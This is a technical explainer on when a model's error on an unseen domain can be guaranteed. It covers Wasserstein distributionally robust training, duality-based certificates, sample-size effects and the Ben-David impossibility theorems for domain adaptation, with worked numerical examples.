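# When a model's performance on an unseen domain can be guaranteed: impossibility results and the limits of Wasserstein distributionally robust training

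## What would it mean to guarantee a model's performance on an unseen domain?

Domain adaptation studies machine learning models that are trained in one setting and used in another. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic model that another hospital developed, or a shop might apply last year's sales model to this year's customers. Textbook learning theory assumes that the training data and the later data come from the same probability distribution, under which good results on held-out test data carry over to use. Those results may not carry over when the distributions differ. One much-studied method, Wasserstein distributionally robust training, guarantees an upper limit on the model's average loss in every setting close enough to the training data.

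*NeuroPlast*, a paper on medical image classification, reports on a classifier trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays of children in Guangzhou. It classified 97.9% of cases correctly within that collection, but only 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh, with no retraining. A domain here is a joint distribution, which fixes how often each input occurs together with each label. Guangzhou is the source domain, which supplies the labelled training data, and the second collection is the target domain, on which the model is used.

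A loss ℓ puts a price on each prediction. The zero-one loss charges 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The target risk of a model h is its expected loss on the target domain T,

R(h, T) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from T,

and for the zero-one loss this is simply the error rate. The X-ray model's error was about 2% on the source and 20.5% on the target. Nearly all the new mistakes were false alarms. The model still caught 99.4% of the pneumonias but cleared only 59.4% of the healthy patients. If those two rates held at a hospital where one X-ray in ten showed pneumonia, the error would be about 37%. So a guarantee has to name the distribution it is about; "other hospitals" is too vague to have an error rate.

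Developers cannot minimise the target risk directly because they do not have the target distribution. Instead, they usually use empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which selects from a set of candidate predictors, called the hypothesis class, the one with the smallest average loss on the training sample. For a neural network, the hypothesis class contains every function that some setting of the weights produces. The zero-one loss changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training, and developers minimise a smooth surrogate loss such as cross-entropy instead. An upper bound on the surrogate gives an upper bound on the error rate only if the surrogate, suitably scaled, never falls below the zero-one loss.

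Performance on an unseen domain is hard to guarantee partly because it does not always drop. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested pneumonia detectors across three American hospital systems and found significantly worse results at outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. Differences between sites are easy to find, but it is much harder to tell which of them will hurt a given model. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 measurements that vary over a patient's stay across three intensive care databases. Between any two databases, 18 to 29 of the measurements differed significantly in all four of mean, variance, minimum and maximum.

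### What is known about the target, and what may have changed

The performance guarantee a learner can give depends on what data it has from the target domain. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "domain generalisation" for the case where the learner has none, not even unlabelled inputs. The learner must then rely entirely on assumptions about the target.

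In unsupervised domain adaptation, the new hospital provides X-rays that no radiologist has read. These show the target's marginal distribution (the distribution of its inputs) and can be compared with the source inputs, but they contain no information about labels. Much of the negative theory concerns this situation. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates seven hardness results, and five of them cover a learner with unlabelled target data.

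Having even a few labelled cases from the target domain helps a good deal, because one can count the model's mistakes on them. With 100 randomly drawn cases, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error of an already fixed model within 14 percentage points of the observed error, with 95% probability, however different the domains are. Training a model on so few labels is harder. In the sepsis study, a network trained on an American database and used unchanged on the Swiss one reached an AUROC of 0.689. (AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.) A network trained from scratch on 5% of the Swiss training data reached only 0.567, and one trained on all of it reached 0.748.

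Without labels from the new domain, we don't know whether the label probabilities given an input have changed. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but these probabilities stay the same. For example, the new hospital may see older patients, while any particular X-ray is as likely to show pneumonia there as before. Under conditional shift, the label probabilities given an input differ between the domains. Duan and colleagues, who call this concept shift, describe an American online retailer that trained a model to predict which new customers would not return. The retailer trained it on customers from before its first "buy one, get two free" promotion, then applied it to customers who came after. Large discounts offered by email were associated with a higher risk of leaving before the promotion and a lower risk after it. The mix of customers also changed, and the AUROC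 of a neural network fell from 0.729 to 0.676. The retailer could not see the reversal when it deployed the model, because it only learns whether a customer has left a year after the first purchase.

Real shifts tend to be mixtures like this one. Hospitals differ in how they assign the label "sepsis", which is conditional shift almost by definition. The models of childhood appendicitis in *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* did worse at a second hospital partly because the share of children with the disease differed there. A change in prevalence usually alters both the inputs and the label probabilities. For example, the same ambiguous scan is more likely to mean disease where disease is common.

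### Distance as the cost of moving mass

Defining "close enough to the training data" requires a distance between distributions. The tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) explains the Wasserstein distance with piles of dirt. Each distribution is a pile with total mass 1, and the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. In the simplest version, the work of moving some dirt is its mass times the distance it travels.

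Suppose the source has half its mass at 0 and half at 4 on a line, and the target has half at 1 and half at 6. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the mass can move to turn the source into the target. Moving the mass at 0 to 1 and the mass at 4 to 6 achieves this minimum, which is ½·1 + ½·2 = 1.5. Moving the mass at 0 to 6 and the mass at 4 to 1 also produces the target, but the average distance is 4.5.

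For labelled examples the cost must also cover a change of label:

c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = |x − x′| + κ·1[y ≠ y′].

The last factor equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree, so relabelling a unit of mass adds κ to the transport cost. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, used a transport cost of this form and interpreted κ as the degree of trust in the training labels.

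Suppose the source mass at 0 is labelled "healthy" and the mass at 4 "ill", and the target has the same two positions with the labels swapped. The inputs look identical, so the distance between the marginal distributions is zero. The distance between the joint distributions is either κ, for relabelling all the mass in place, or 4, for moving the healthy mass to 4 and the ill mass to 0, whichever is smaller. It is therefore 1 if κ = 1, and 4 if κ = 10.

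It is still 4 if κ is infinite. An infinite κ stops mass from changing its label, but mass can still move to another input and keep its label, so the label probabilities at a given input can change. For example, moving the healthy mass and the ill mass both to 2, at a total cost of 2, puts both labels at that input. This contradicts the remark by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues that κ = ∞ leaves only distributions in which no input carries both labels. Duan and colleagues use an infinite label cost to represent covariate shift, but the match is only approximate because the label probabilities can change.

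An infinite κ does fix the overall share of each label. In the data of Zech and colleagues, pneumonia appears in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. With κ = ∞, these two domains are infinitely far apart, whatever the images look like. With a finite κ, the distance is at least 0.33κ, because at least 33% of the mass has to change its label.

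### The uncertainty set and the robust objective

The uncertainty set is the collection of distributions against which the model should hold up. Here it is a Wasserstein ball, which many authors call an ambiguity set: all distributions Q whose distance from the training sample P̂ is at most a chosen radius ρ. Wasserstein robust training then solves

minimise over h in the hypothesis class: the maximum of R(h, Q) over all Q with W(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ.

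One can think of an adversary who sees the model and then moves the data within a transport budget of ρ. If ρ = 0, the adversary cannot move the data, and the problem reduces to empirical risk minimization (ERM).

The two-point source shows how ERM and robust training differ. Consider classifiers that predict "ill" above some threshold. Thresholds at 1 and 2 both make no training errors, so ERM does not distinguish between them. Suppose ρ = 0.2 and κ = ∞, so the adversary can move points but not relabel them. If the threshold is at 1, the adversary can move 0.2 of the mass from the healthy point across a gap of 1, for a worst-case error of 20%. If the threshold is at 2, every point is 2 away from the boundary, so the same budget moves only 0.1 of the mass across and the worst-case error is 10%. Robust training therefore selects the midpoint, 2. If κ = 1, however, the adversary can relabel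 20% of the data without moving any points, so both thresholds have a worst-case error of 20% and robust training no longer favors the midpoint.

If the target domain lies inside the Wasserstein ball, the worst-case risk over the ball is an upper bound on the target risk. But Kuhn and colleagues designed the ball to cover the gap between a finite sample and the distribution that produced it. That gap closes as the sample grows, while the distance to another hospital's distribution does not. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a small radius may leave the target outside the ball and a large one makes the model more conservative.

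### Three different promises

People use "guarantee" for at least three statements that do not imply one another.

A certificate is a number computed for one fixed model, however that model was found, that is an upper bound on its target risk if the stated assumptions hold. For instance, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compute the worst-case error rate of a given logistic classifier over a Wasserstein ball by solving a linear program. With a suitable radius, this rate bounds the true error with high probability when there is no shift between training and use. A correct certificate is still useless, or vacuous, if its bound is no better than "at most 100% error", which is true of every classifier.

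A bound on excess loss limits how far the model's target risk, R(h, T), exceeds the smallest target risk in the hypothesis class. *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides (Tian, 2024), gives a version that builds on *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues, 2010). For a model that minimises training error on the source, the excess is at most a sampling term, plus twice the average disagreement between the two domains' labelling rules, plus twice a distance between their input distributions. Nobody can measure the disagreement term without target labels. A model with a small excess can also be a bad one. If no candidate gets below 25% error at the new hospital, a model with 26% error is nearly optimal but may be useless. Li and colleagues note that most earlier theory of robust training did not bound the excess on the target. It bounded the excess on the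 source, or the excess in worst-case loss over the ball, and a model can be close to the best in the worst case while another does far better on the actual target.

The most ambitious guarantee covers a learner, meaning the procedure that turns data into a model, across a whole class of problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) defines it for learners that receive labelled source data and unlabelled target data. A condition on the two domains and the hypothesis class suffices for adaptation if a single learner gets within any chosen ε of the best target error, with any chosen probability below 1, on every pair of domains that meets the condition. The sample sizes needed may depend on ε and that probability but not on the pair, since the pair is not known in advance.

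### An impossibility theorem is not a loose bound

Suppose someone proves that a model's target error is at most 60% when the actual error is 5%. The bound is loose, and a sharper analysis might lower it to 10% with the same data and assumptions, so the 60% mostly reflects how the bound was proved.

An impossibility theorem, by contrast, shows that every learner must have at least a certain error on some problem its assumptions allow. Statisticians call this a minimax lower bound. Suppose the new hospital's scanner produces images unlike any in the source data, and that two possible versions of the hospital, A and B, have the same images but opposite labels on every one. Both satisfy covariate shift, because the source has no such images whose labels could contradict either version. A learner without target labels receives identical data in the two cases. If its classifier errs on a share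 e of the images at A, it errs on 1 − e of them at B, so its error is at least 50% at one of the two. This holds for any algorithm, so a better network or a larger source sample cannot remove the bound. The negative theorems of Ben-David, Luu and colleagues likewise apply to every learner that has no labels from the target.

The theorem rules out success at both hospitals, but it does not make A hard, and an added assumption that excludes B removes the obstacle, provided the assumption is true. Another response is to replace the worst case with an average. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) do this in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, objecting that worst-case analysis gives too much weight to hard but rare problems. They put a probability distribution over the problems the learner might face and average its target risk over them. The best learner then predicts the most probable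 label for each input given the data, though some error remains that no learner can avoid. If A has a probability of 90%, that learner uses A's labels for every image, so its average error is 10%, but it gets every image wrong at hospital B.

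## Why does a Wasserstein ball bound the target error, and how is the bound computed?

The basic guarantee takes two lines to prove. If the joint target distribution T lies in the ball, it is one of the distributions over which the maximum runs, so

R(h, T) ≤ maximum of R(h, Q) over all Q with W(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, used this argument for the case where training data and later data come from the same distribution. The right-hand side of the bound depends only on the model, the training sample and the radius, so computing it requires no target data. The bound also holds for every model at once, so it still holds if the developer picked h using the training data.

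The argument works for any set that contains T, not only a Wasserstein ball. A Wasserstein ball is used because some popular alternatives cannot contain a realistic target. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same point. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that a Kullback–Leibler ball around a finite sample never contains a distribution with a density, however large the sample. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) compares the grey-level histogram of a low-contrast copy of a photograph with those of the original and of a version too dark to make out. By the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the dark version was closer to the copy (2.33, against 5.05 for the original). By the Wasserstein distance, the original was closer (30.7, against 84.0), because its grey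 levels differed only slightly from the copy's.

The target's joint distribution of inputs and labels has to be in the ball, so matching the input distribution is not enough. In the earlier example, where healthy patients at 0 and ill patients at 4 swap labels, the threshold at 2 had a worst-case error of 20% for κ = 1 and a radius of 0.2. Its error on the swapped target is 100%. The certificate is still correct, because that target lies outside the ball.

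### From transport cost to a bound on risk

A second route to a guarantee starts from how fast the loss can change. Write z = (x, y) for a labelled example and ℓ(z) for the loss of a fixed model on it. Suppose the loss has Lipschitz constant L with respect to the transport cost c, so that |ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′)| ≤ L·c(z, z′) for every pair of examples. Now take any plan that moves the source distribution S onto T, and let z be where a bit of mass starts and z′ where it ends up. Then

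R(h, T) − R(h, S) = E[ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z)] ≤ L·E[c(z, z′)].

The left-hand side is the same for every plan, so we may as well use the cheapest one, whose average cost is the Wasserstein distance:

R(h, T) ≤ R(h, S) + L·W₁(S, T).

The subscript 1 marks the type-1 distance, which averages the distances that mass moves. (The type-2 distance averages squared distances and then takes a square root.) A theorem by Kantorovich and Rubinstein states that W₁(S, T) equals the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, taken over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1. The derivation needs only the easy half, that no such difference exceeds W₁(S, T). The full theorem implies that, for any given S and T, functions with constant L can come arbitrarily close to the bound, so improving it requires knowing more about the loss than its Lipschitz constant.

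L depends on how the loss changes with the label as well as with the input. Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, bound L for the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y·s(x)}, where the label y is +1 or −1 and s(x) is the model's score. If the score is at most M in absolute value and has Lipschitz constant L₀, then L is at most max{2M, L₀} when the label cost is 1, and at most max{2M/κ, L₀} when the label cost is κ.

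In the swapped hospital example, let the inputs lie between 0 and 4, with "ill" as +1, and take the score s(x) = (x − 2)/2, which has M = 1 and L₀ = ½. The source hinge loss is 0. If κ = 1, then L = 2 and the distance is 1, so the bound on the target loss is 2. If κ = 10, then L = ½ and the distance is 4, so the bound is again 2. The true target loss is also 2. Raising the label cost κ increased the distance between the domains but reduced L by the same factor.

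### When the worst case is a penalty on the slope

The Lipschitz bound applies to every distribution within ρ of the source, so the worst case over a type-1 ball around S is at most R(h, S) + ρL. It equals this amount if the adversary can keep buying L units of loss for each unit of transport. Gao and Kleywegt's duality theorem gives the condition in terms of the loss's growth rate, the rate at which it climbs very far from the data. If the space is unbounded and the growth rate equals L, then

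maximum of R(h, Q) over the ball = R(h, S) + ρL.

The adversary approaches the bound by moving a small mass ρ/D over a large distance D. This uses the full radius ρ and raises the average loss by nearly ρL when D is large. A convex loss on an unbounded space meets the condition because its slope along any direction never decreases. For logistic regression with fixed labels, the worst case is the average logistic loss plus ρ times the size of the weight vector. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues had already found that robust logistic regression with κ = ∞ reduces to this regularised form. If κ is finite, the formula still holds as long as no correctly classified training point is further than κ from the decision boundary. For a point further away, changing the label raises the loss more per unit of Wasserstein distance than moving the point does, so the true worst case is larger.

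Equality can fail on a bounded space. Suppose the input is the brightness of a pixel between 0 and 1, the loss equals the brightness, and every source pixel is already at 1. The formula gives 1 + ρ, but no distribution has an average loss above 1. For bounded data such as images, R(h, S) + ρL is still a valid upper bound but may exceed the actual worst case.

A loss can also grow too fast for a Wasserstein ball to give a finite bound. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider the squared loss z² with all the source mass at 0. With a type-1 radius of 0.1, the adversary can move one ten-thousandth of the mass to 1,000, which raises the average loss from 0 to 100. Moving less mass farther raises the average loss without limit, so the certificate is infinite at every positive radius.

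Let ρ be W₁(S, T), the smallest radius at which a ball around the source contains the target. Where equality holds, the robust certificate is then R(h, S) + L·W₁(S, T), which is the domain adaptation bound derived above. Robust training is therefore a way to minimise that bound, and it shares the bound's main difficulty, which is that the distance between joint distributions depends on the target's labels. Lee and Raginsky also show that the certificate exceeds the risk of any target in the ball by at most 2Lρ. The factor of 2 arises because the target and the worst distribution may lie on opposite sides of the source.

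### Strong duality

Outside these special cases, computing the worst case looks hopeless at first, because it means searching over infinitely many distributions. Strong duality turns the search into a minimisation over a single number γ:

maximum of R(h, Q) over the ball = minimum over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E[ max over z′ of ( ℓ(z′) − γ·c(z, z′) ) ] }, with z drawn from P̂.

One can read γ as a penalty per unit of transport. For each training example z, the expression inside the expectation is the highest loss any replacement z′ can reach after subtracting the penalty for moving z to z′. Keeping z unchanged incurs no penalty, so this value is never below ℓ(z). The expectation averages these values over the training data, and γρ is the penalty for using the whole transport budget. If γ is too small, examples move further than the budget allows and the expectation is too large, while too large a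 γ inflates γρ. At the best γ, the total equals the true worst case, and γ is the rate at which the certificate rises as the radius ρ grows.

It is easy to see that the right-hand side is never too small. Take any Q in the ball and a plan that reaches it at a cost of at most ρ. For every γ,

R(h, Q) = E[ℓ(z′)] ≤ E[ℓ(z′) − γ·c(z, z′)] + γρ,

and no z′ can do better than the inner maximum. So any γ gives a valid certificate, and a badly chosen one is merely loose. The hard part is to prove that some γ closes the gap completely. Two teams published proofs within days of each other: Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, for general transport costs, and Gao and Kleywegt for costs that are powers of a distance. Both assume that the loss is upper semicontinuous, which for the zero-one loss means counting points exactly on the decision boundary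 as errors. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, later gave a short proof for arbitrary transport costs and measurable losses, under a technical measurability condition.

The formula also shows what the worst distribution looks like. Blanchet and Murthy show that the adversary either uses the whole budget or has enough to move all the mass to where the loss is highest. Gao and Kleywegt show that with N training examples, a worst distribution, if one exists, needs at most N + 1 points. Each example's mass moves to a single point, except that one example's mass may be split between two.

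The inner maximum is hard to compute in practice. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn reduce the whole problem to a finite convex program, and in some cases a linear program, when the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. Neural networks don't have this structure, so developers usually search for z′ by gradient ascent, which amounts to generating an adversarial example. The search may stop short of the true maximum, in which case the computed value underestimates the worst case and can't serve as a certificate.

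### Counting errors instead of losses

The zero-one loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite and the Lipschitz bound is useless for it. The dual formula still works. Let d(z) be the smallest distance example z must move to be misclassified, which is 0 if the model already gets it wrong. Moving z that far gives a loss of 1 minus a penalty of γ·d(z), while leaving a correctly classified example in place gives 0, so the inner maximum is the larger of 1 − γ·d(z) and 0.

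*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) shows that, for a finite sample with fixed labels, finding the worst-case error over the ball is a fractional knapsack problem. The adversary moves as much mass as possible across the decision boundary without exceeding the budget, and may move part of a point's mass. The best strategy is greedy, starting with the points nearest to misclassification and continuing outwards until the budget runs out.

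For example, a model might correctly classify four equally weighted points at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 from misclassification. The labels are fixed, and the type-1 Wasserstein radius is 0.15.

| Distance to misclassification | Mass moved | Budget spent | Error so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |

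After the first two points, 0.075 of the budget remains. Moving all of the third point would use 0.125, so the adversary moves only 0.075/0.5 = 0.15 of mass. The certified error is therefore 0.65. The dual formula gives the same value at γ = 2: 2 × 0.15 + ¼ × (0.8 + 0.6 + 0 + 0) = 0.65.

65% is high for a model with no training errors, especially when only one of the four points is within 0.15 of misclassification. If the adversary could move each point by at most 0.15, the usual setting for adversarial examples, the worst-case error would be 25%. The Wasserstein radius limits only the average distance moved across all the data, so the adversary can move some points less than 0.15 and others more. At a radius of 0.45, the average of the four points' distances to misclassification, the certificate reaches 100%.

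Allowing label changes raises the certified error, because turning any point into an error then takes at most κ per unit of mass. With κ = 0.3, the remaining 0.075 is enough to relabel the whole third point, which brings the certified error to 0.75.

When the radius ρ is too small to move even one whole point across the boundary, the worst-case error is the training error plus ρ divided by the smallest distance from a correctly classified point to the boundary. In the example, this is 10ρ for radii up to 0.025. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, for a small enough radius, the classifier that minimises this certificate has the largest margin among those with the fewest training errors. At larger radii, points beyond the nearest one also matter. The certified error stays at or below a fraction r exactly when moving the nearest fraction r of the data across the boundary requires a radius of at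 least ρ.

This calculation assumes that the distances are known. A simple formula gives them for a linear classifier, but *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) notes that exact distances can be difficult to compute for nonlinear classifiers. The paper's method searches for nearby misclassified inputs and then allocates the mass optimally, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case error. If the search missed the nearest error for the second point above and returned a distance of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the greedy calculation would give 0.55, which is ten percentage points too low. Certifying a network therefore requires distances that are guaranteed not to exceed the true ones.

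### What a finite sample adds

The Lipschitz bound compared the target with the source distribution S, but the ball is centred on the sample P̂, so its radius must allow for sampling error even if the target distribution is the same as S.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn choose a radius large enough for the ball to contain S with a chosen probability, and apply the containment argument. For data in d dimensions, with d above 2 and tails that fall off fast enough, their radius shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of sample points. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. Each sample point has to represent a region of volume 1/n, whose side is n^(−1/d), so the mass has to move roughly that far. With 10,000 points, that distance is about 0.4 in 10 dimensions and 0.91 in 100. Halving the radius takes 2^d times as much data, or 1,024 times as much in 10 dimensions.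 For a medical image with thousands of pixels, the radius hardly shrinks as data are added.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider this radius over-conservative and recommend choosing the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation instead. One of their reasons is that the ball doesn't have to contain S for the certificate to be valid, although containment is sufficient. The worst case over the ball may exceed the true risk even when S lies outside it.

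Later work builds on this observation. For example, when the worst case is a slope penalty, the certificate is R(h, P̂) + ρL. Ordinary learning theory shows that, with high probability, R(h, S) is at most R(h, P̂) + C/√n for every model h in the hypothesis class, where C depends on how rich the class is. The certificate is therefore valid when ρL ≥ C/√n, so a radius of order n^(−1/2) is enough in any dimension. This holds even though the ball may well miss S, because the ball only needs to contain some distribution on which the model does at least as badly as on S.

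Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, prove a result of this kind for type-2 balls and for general classes of smooth losses on a bounded space. "Exact" means that the certificate bounds the true risk without any added error term. They need the loss to have some slope on average for every model in the class, much as the argument above fails if L can be zero. Their theorem covers shifted targets too. With high probability, the certificate bounds the risk on every distribution T for which

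W₂(S, T)² ≤ ρ(ρ − ρₙ),

where ρₙ is of order n^(−1/2). If ρₙ = 0.02 and the developer chooses ρ = 0.1, the certificate covers targets up to a distance of about 0.089 from the source. If the developer chooses ρ = 0.02, it covers the source and nothing further away. More data reduces ρₙ towards zero, but the radius still has to be at least as large as the shift.

The radius also has an upper limit, which Azizian and colleagues call the critical radius. Beyond it, for at least one model in the class, the adversary can move all the source mass to where the loss is highest, so the worst case no longer depends on the data. The theorem applies up to a little under half the critical radius. The four-point example has the same kind of threshold at a radius of 0.45, where the certificate reaches 100%.

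Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, drop the smoothness conditions. Their theorem needs a bounded space and continuous losses, so it covers neural networks with ReLU activations. It also allows general continuous transport costs, including those with a finite label cost. It doesn't cover the zero-one loss, which isn't continuous, or an infinite label cost.

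Le and Malick measure the radius in units of transport cost, so with a squared-distance cost, their radius of order n^(−1/2) corresponds to a distance of order n^(−1/4). The constants are large. If the losses and their measure of the class's complexity are at most 1 and equal to 1 respectively, the constant in front of n^(−1/2) is above 48, and the theorem applies at a radius of 0.1 only with more than 230,000 examples. For parametric models, the complexity grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so for a large network the theorem gives a rate but not a usable radius. It also bounds only the source risk, not the risk on a shifted target.

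The older containment argument extends to a shifted target. By the triangle inequality, the type-1 Wasserstein distance from the sample to the target is at most the distance from the sample to the source plus the distance from the source to the target. A ball around the sample contains the target if its radius is at least this sum, though the sample-to-source distance shrinks only at the rate n^(−1/d).

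Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, keep the radius fixed as the sample grows, which is the natural setting when the shift is real. They compare the smallest achievable worst-case loss around the sample with the smallest achievable one around the true source. For losses between 0 and 1 and 10,000 examples, the chance that the sample value is below the source value by more than a complexity term plus 0.02 is at most 0.03%. Under suitable assumptions, the complexity term vanishes as the sample grows. Their result covers a wide range of transport costs, including ones that keep labels fixed. With more data, the certificate therefore approaches the worst case over all distributions within ρ of the source, rather than the risk on the actual target.

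### How good is the model that robust training finds?

Lee and Raginsky ask how the model that minimises the worst-case loss on the sample compares with the best model available. Their example uses training data drawn evenly from the interval between 0 and 1, while later data may fall anywhere up to 2. One model has a loss of 1 everywhere, and the other has a loss of 0 below 1 and a large loss, such as 100, from 1 upwards. ERM always picks the second model, because the training data never reach 1. Suppose there are 20 training points, the largest is at 0.98, and the radius is 0.001. The radius is just large enough for the adversary to move the largest point to 1, which gives the second model a worst-case loss of 100/20 = 5. Robust training therefore picks the first model, whose loss is still 1.

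Their general theorem assumes a bounded space with diameter B, losses between 0 and M, and a Lipschitz constant of at most L for every model. Let ĥ be the model with the smallest worst-case loss around the sample. For a type-1 ball, with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case loss of ĥ around the true source exceeds the smallest achievable one by at most

48·K/√n + 48·L·B/√n + 3M·√(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

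where K measures the richness of the class. The radius doesn't appear, so asking for more robustness doesn't slow down learning in this bound. For a type-2 ball the middle term becomes 48·L·B²/(ρ√n), which blows up as the radius shrinks. Lee and Raginsky attribute this to their use of the Lipschitz assumption.

With K, L, B and M all equal to 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.10 for a million examples. For 10,000 examples it is about 1.0, which is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1.

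The theorem compares the worst-case risk of ĥ with the smallest worst-case risk in the class, but a developer would rather know how ĥ compares with the best model for the target. If the target lies within ρ of the source, combining the theorem with the 2Lρ overshoot shows that the target risk of ĥ is at most the smallest target risk in the class, plus 2Lρ, plus the sampling terms above. Lee and Raginsky's domain adaptation theorem, discussed later, uses the same reasoning with a radius estimated from unlabelled data. Only the sampling terms vanish as n grows, so with L = 1 and a target known to lie within 0.1 of the source, the guarantee allows the target risk of ĥ to be 0.2 above the smallest in the class, even with unlimited source data.

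## Can target error be guaranteed without any labels from the target domain?

The bounds above that cover a shifted target assume a limit on the distance between source and target. That distance depends on labels as well as inputs, so a developer with only unlabelled target inputs cannot measure it. In their 2010 impossibility paper, Ben-David and colleagues asked whether other assumptions could replace this limit. They examined three that were common at the time and found that only one pair of them is enough.

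One of the three assumptions is covariate shift. Another is that the source and target input distributions are similar, as measured using predictors from the hypothesis class. Any two predictors in the class disagree on some region of inputs, and that region has a probability under each domain. The paper defines the discrepancy between the domains as twice the largest gap between these two probabilities, over all pairs of predictors. A developer can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. The third assumption is a small joint error λ, which means that a single predictor in the class does well on both domains.

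An assumption is "enough", as defined earlier, if a single learner succeeds on every pair of domains that meets it. The discrepancy and the joint error can be larger or smaller, so for them the learner only has to succeed when they are below some threshold, which may depend on the desired accuracy.

### Odd and even points

The central example places twelve points on a line at 0, ξ, 2ξ, ..., 11ξ, with ξ = 2/23 so that they all fit between 0 and 1. The source distribution is uniform over the six odd multiples of ξ, all labeled 0. The target distribution is uniform over the six even multiples, all labeled 1. The hypothesis class contains the threshold classifiers, which predict 1 below some threshold and 0 at or above it.

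Covariate shift holds because the domains share no input at which their labels could conflict. The discrepancy is also small. Two threshold classifiers disagree on an interval, and because odd and even points alternate, the numbers of odd and even points in any interval differ by at most one. The largest gap in probability between the domains is therefore 1/6.

The joint error is large, at 5/6. A threshold between 0 and ξ makes no source errors but gets five of the six target points wrong. Moving the threshold up past the next odd point and the next even point corrects one target error but adds one source error, so no threshold does better.

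Ben-David and colleagues give the discrepancy as ξ and the joint error as 1 − ξ, which would be about 0.09 and 0.91. Counting directly gives 0.17 (or 0.33 with the paper's doubling) and 0.83, so the stated values hold only up to constant factors. This does not affect the argument, because with n points of each kind the discrepancy is 1/n and the joint error is 1 − 1/n. With 1,000 points of each kind, they are 0.001 and 0.999.

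Any threshold classifier without source errors gets at least five of the six target points wrong, so ERM fails here. To extend the result to all learners, the proof adds a second possible target with the same six inputs, all labeled 0. As with the two hospitals earlier, the learner cannot tell the targets apart, and its error rates on them sum to 1. Every sample therefore leads to an error of at least 50% on one target or the other, so on at least one of the two, the learner has an error of at least 50% with probability at least ½. A constant predictor makes no errors on that target, so all of the learner's error there is excess error.

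The paper's Theorem 2 extends this to any hypothesis class with a finite VC dimension on an infinite input space. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, and it is finite for a network of fixed size with ReLU activations. For any required discrepancy, however small, there are a source and a set of target inputs that meet it, and for every learner and all sample sizes there is a labelling that satisfies covariate shift and makes the learner fail as above. To see why, suppose a very large set of points is split at random into two halves. Because the class has limited richness, any region where two of its hypotheses disagree contains a similar share of each half, but knowing the labels on one half does not help predict the labels on the other.

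Theorem 1 concerns the opposite pair of assumptions, covariate shift with a small joint error. Suppose the source spreads 90% of its mass evenly between 0 and 0.9, with label 1 up to 0.7 and label 0 after that. The remaining 10% is on odd points between 0.9 and 1, with label 1. All the target's mass is on even points between 0.9 and 1, and its labels are either all 1 or all 0. If they are all 1, always predicting 1 gives no target errors and 20% source errors. If they are all 0, a threshold at 0.7 gives no target errors and 10% source errors. The joint error is therefore at most 0.2, and it can be made as small as one likes by narrowing the label-0 stretch and the last interval and reducing the source mass on both. The learner still cannot tell the two targets apart, and its errors on them still sum to 1. The discrepancy is now large, since the interval from 0.9 to 1 holds 10% of the source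 and all of the target.

### The pair that is enough

A small discrepancy D and a small joint error λ together do guarantee a low target error, and the proof is short. Let h* be the predictor that achieves the joint error. If a model h errs on a target example, then either h* errs there too or the two disagree. So R(h, T) is at most R(h*, T) plus the share of the target on which h and h* disagree. That share is at most D larger than the share of the source on which they disagree. Where they disagree on a source example, at least one of them is wrong, so the source share is at most R(h, S) + R(h*, S). Adding up gives

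R(h, T) ≤ R(h, S) + D + λ.

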